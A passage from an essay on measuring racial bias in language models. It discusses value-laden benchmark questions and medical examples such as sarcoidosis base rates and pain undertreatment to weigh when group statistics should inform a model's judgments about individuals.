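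Half of the original tests, including all those Zhang and colleagues used, depend on values as well as facts. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the answer counted as correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" and see a low score as a good sign. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick tests whose values they share. Their case is strongest on the factual questions, where a model that ignores group differences is wrong.

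The main reply is that we can infer little about a particular person from a difference between groups. Wang and colleagues left medicine out of their questions, but it provides a clear example. Suppose that 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients with a certain cough have sarcoidosis. A model that ignored race would miss a threefold difference in risk. But a model that diagnosed sarcoidosis in every Black patient and no white patients would be wrong about 94 of every 100 Black patients and would miss both cases among every 100 white patients. The woman whose diagnosis changed from a rare tumour to sarcoidosis when the prompt stated that she was Black is an example of a Black patient misdiagnosed in this way.

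Race could still count as weak evidence, which a clear scan would outweigh. Ahsan and Wallace similarly argue that a model searching one patient's notes for evidence of a disease should rely on those notes and not on how common the disease is in the patient's racial group. But they reject forcing a model to give every group the same rate of positive answers, because that could make it disregard medical facts that are more common in one group.

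For some medical decisions, a model should not follow real-world rates even when they are accurate. Studies of American hospitals have found that Black patients are less likely than white patients to receive pain medication for comparable pain. A model that matched those rates would not exaggerate the disparity, but its recommendations would still leave Black patients' pain undertreated.
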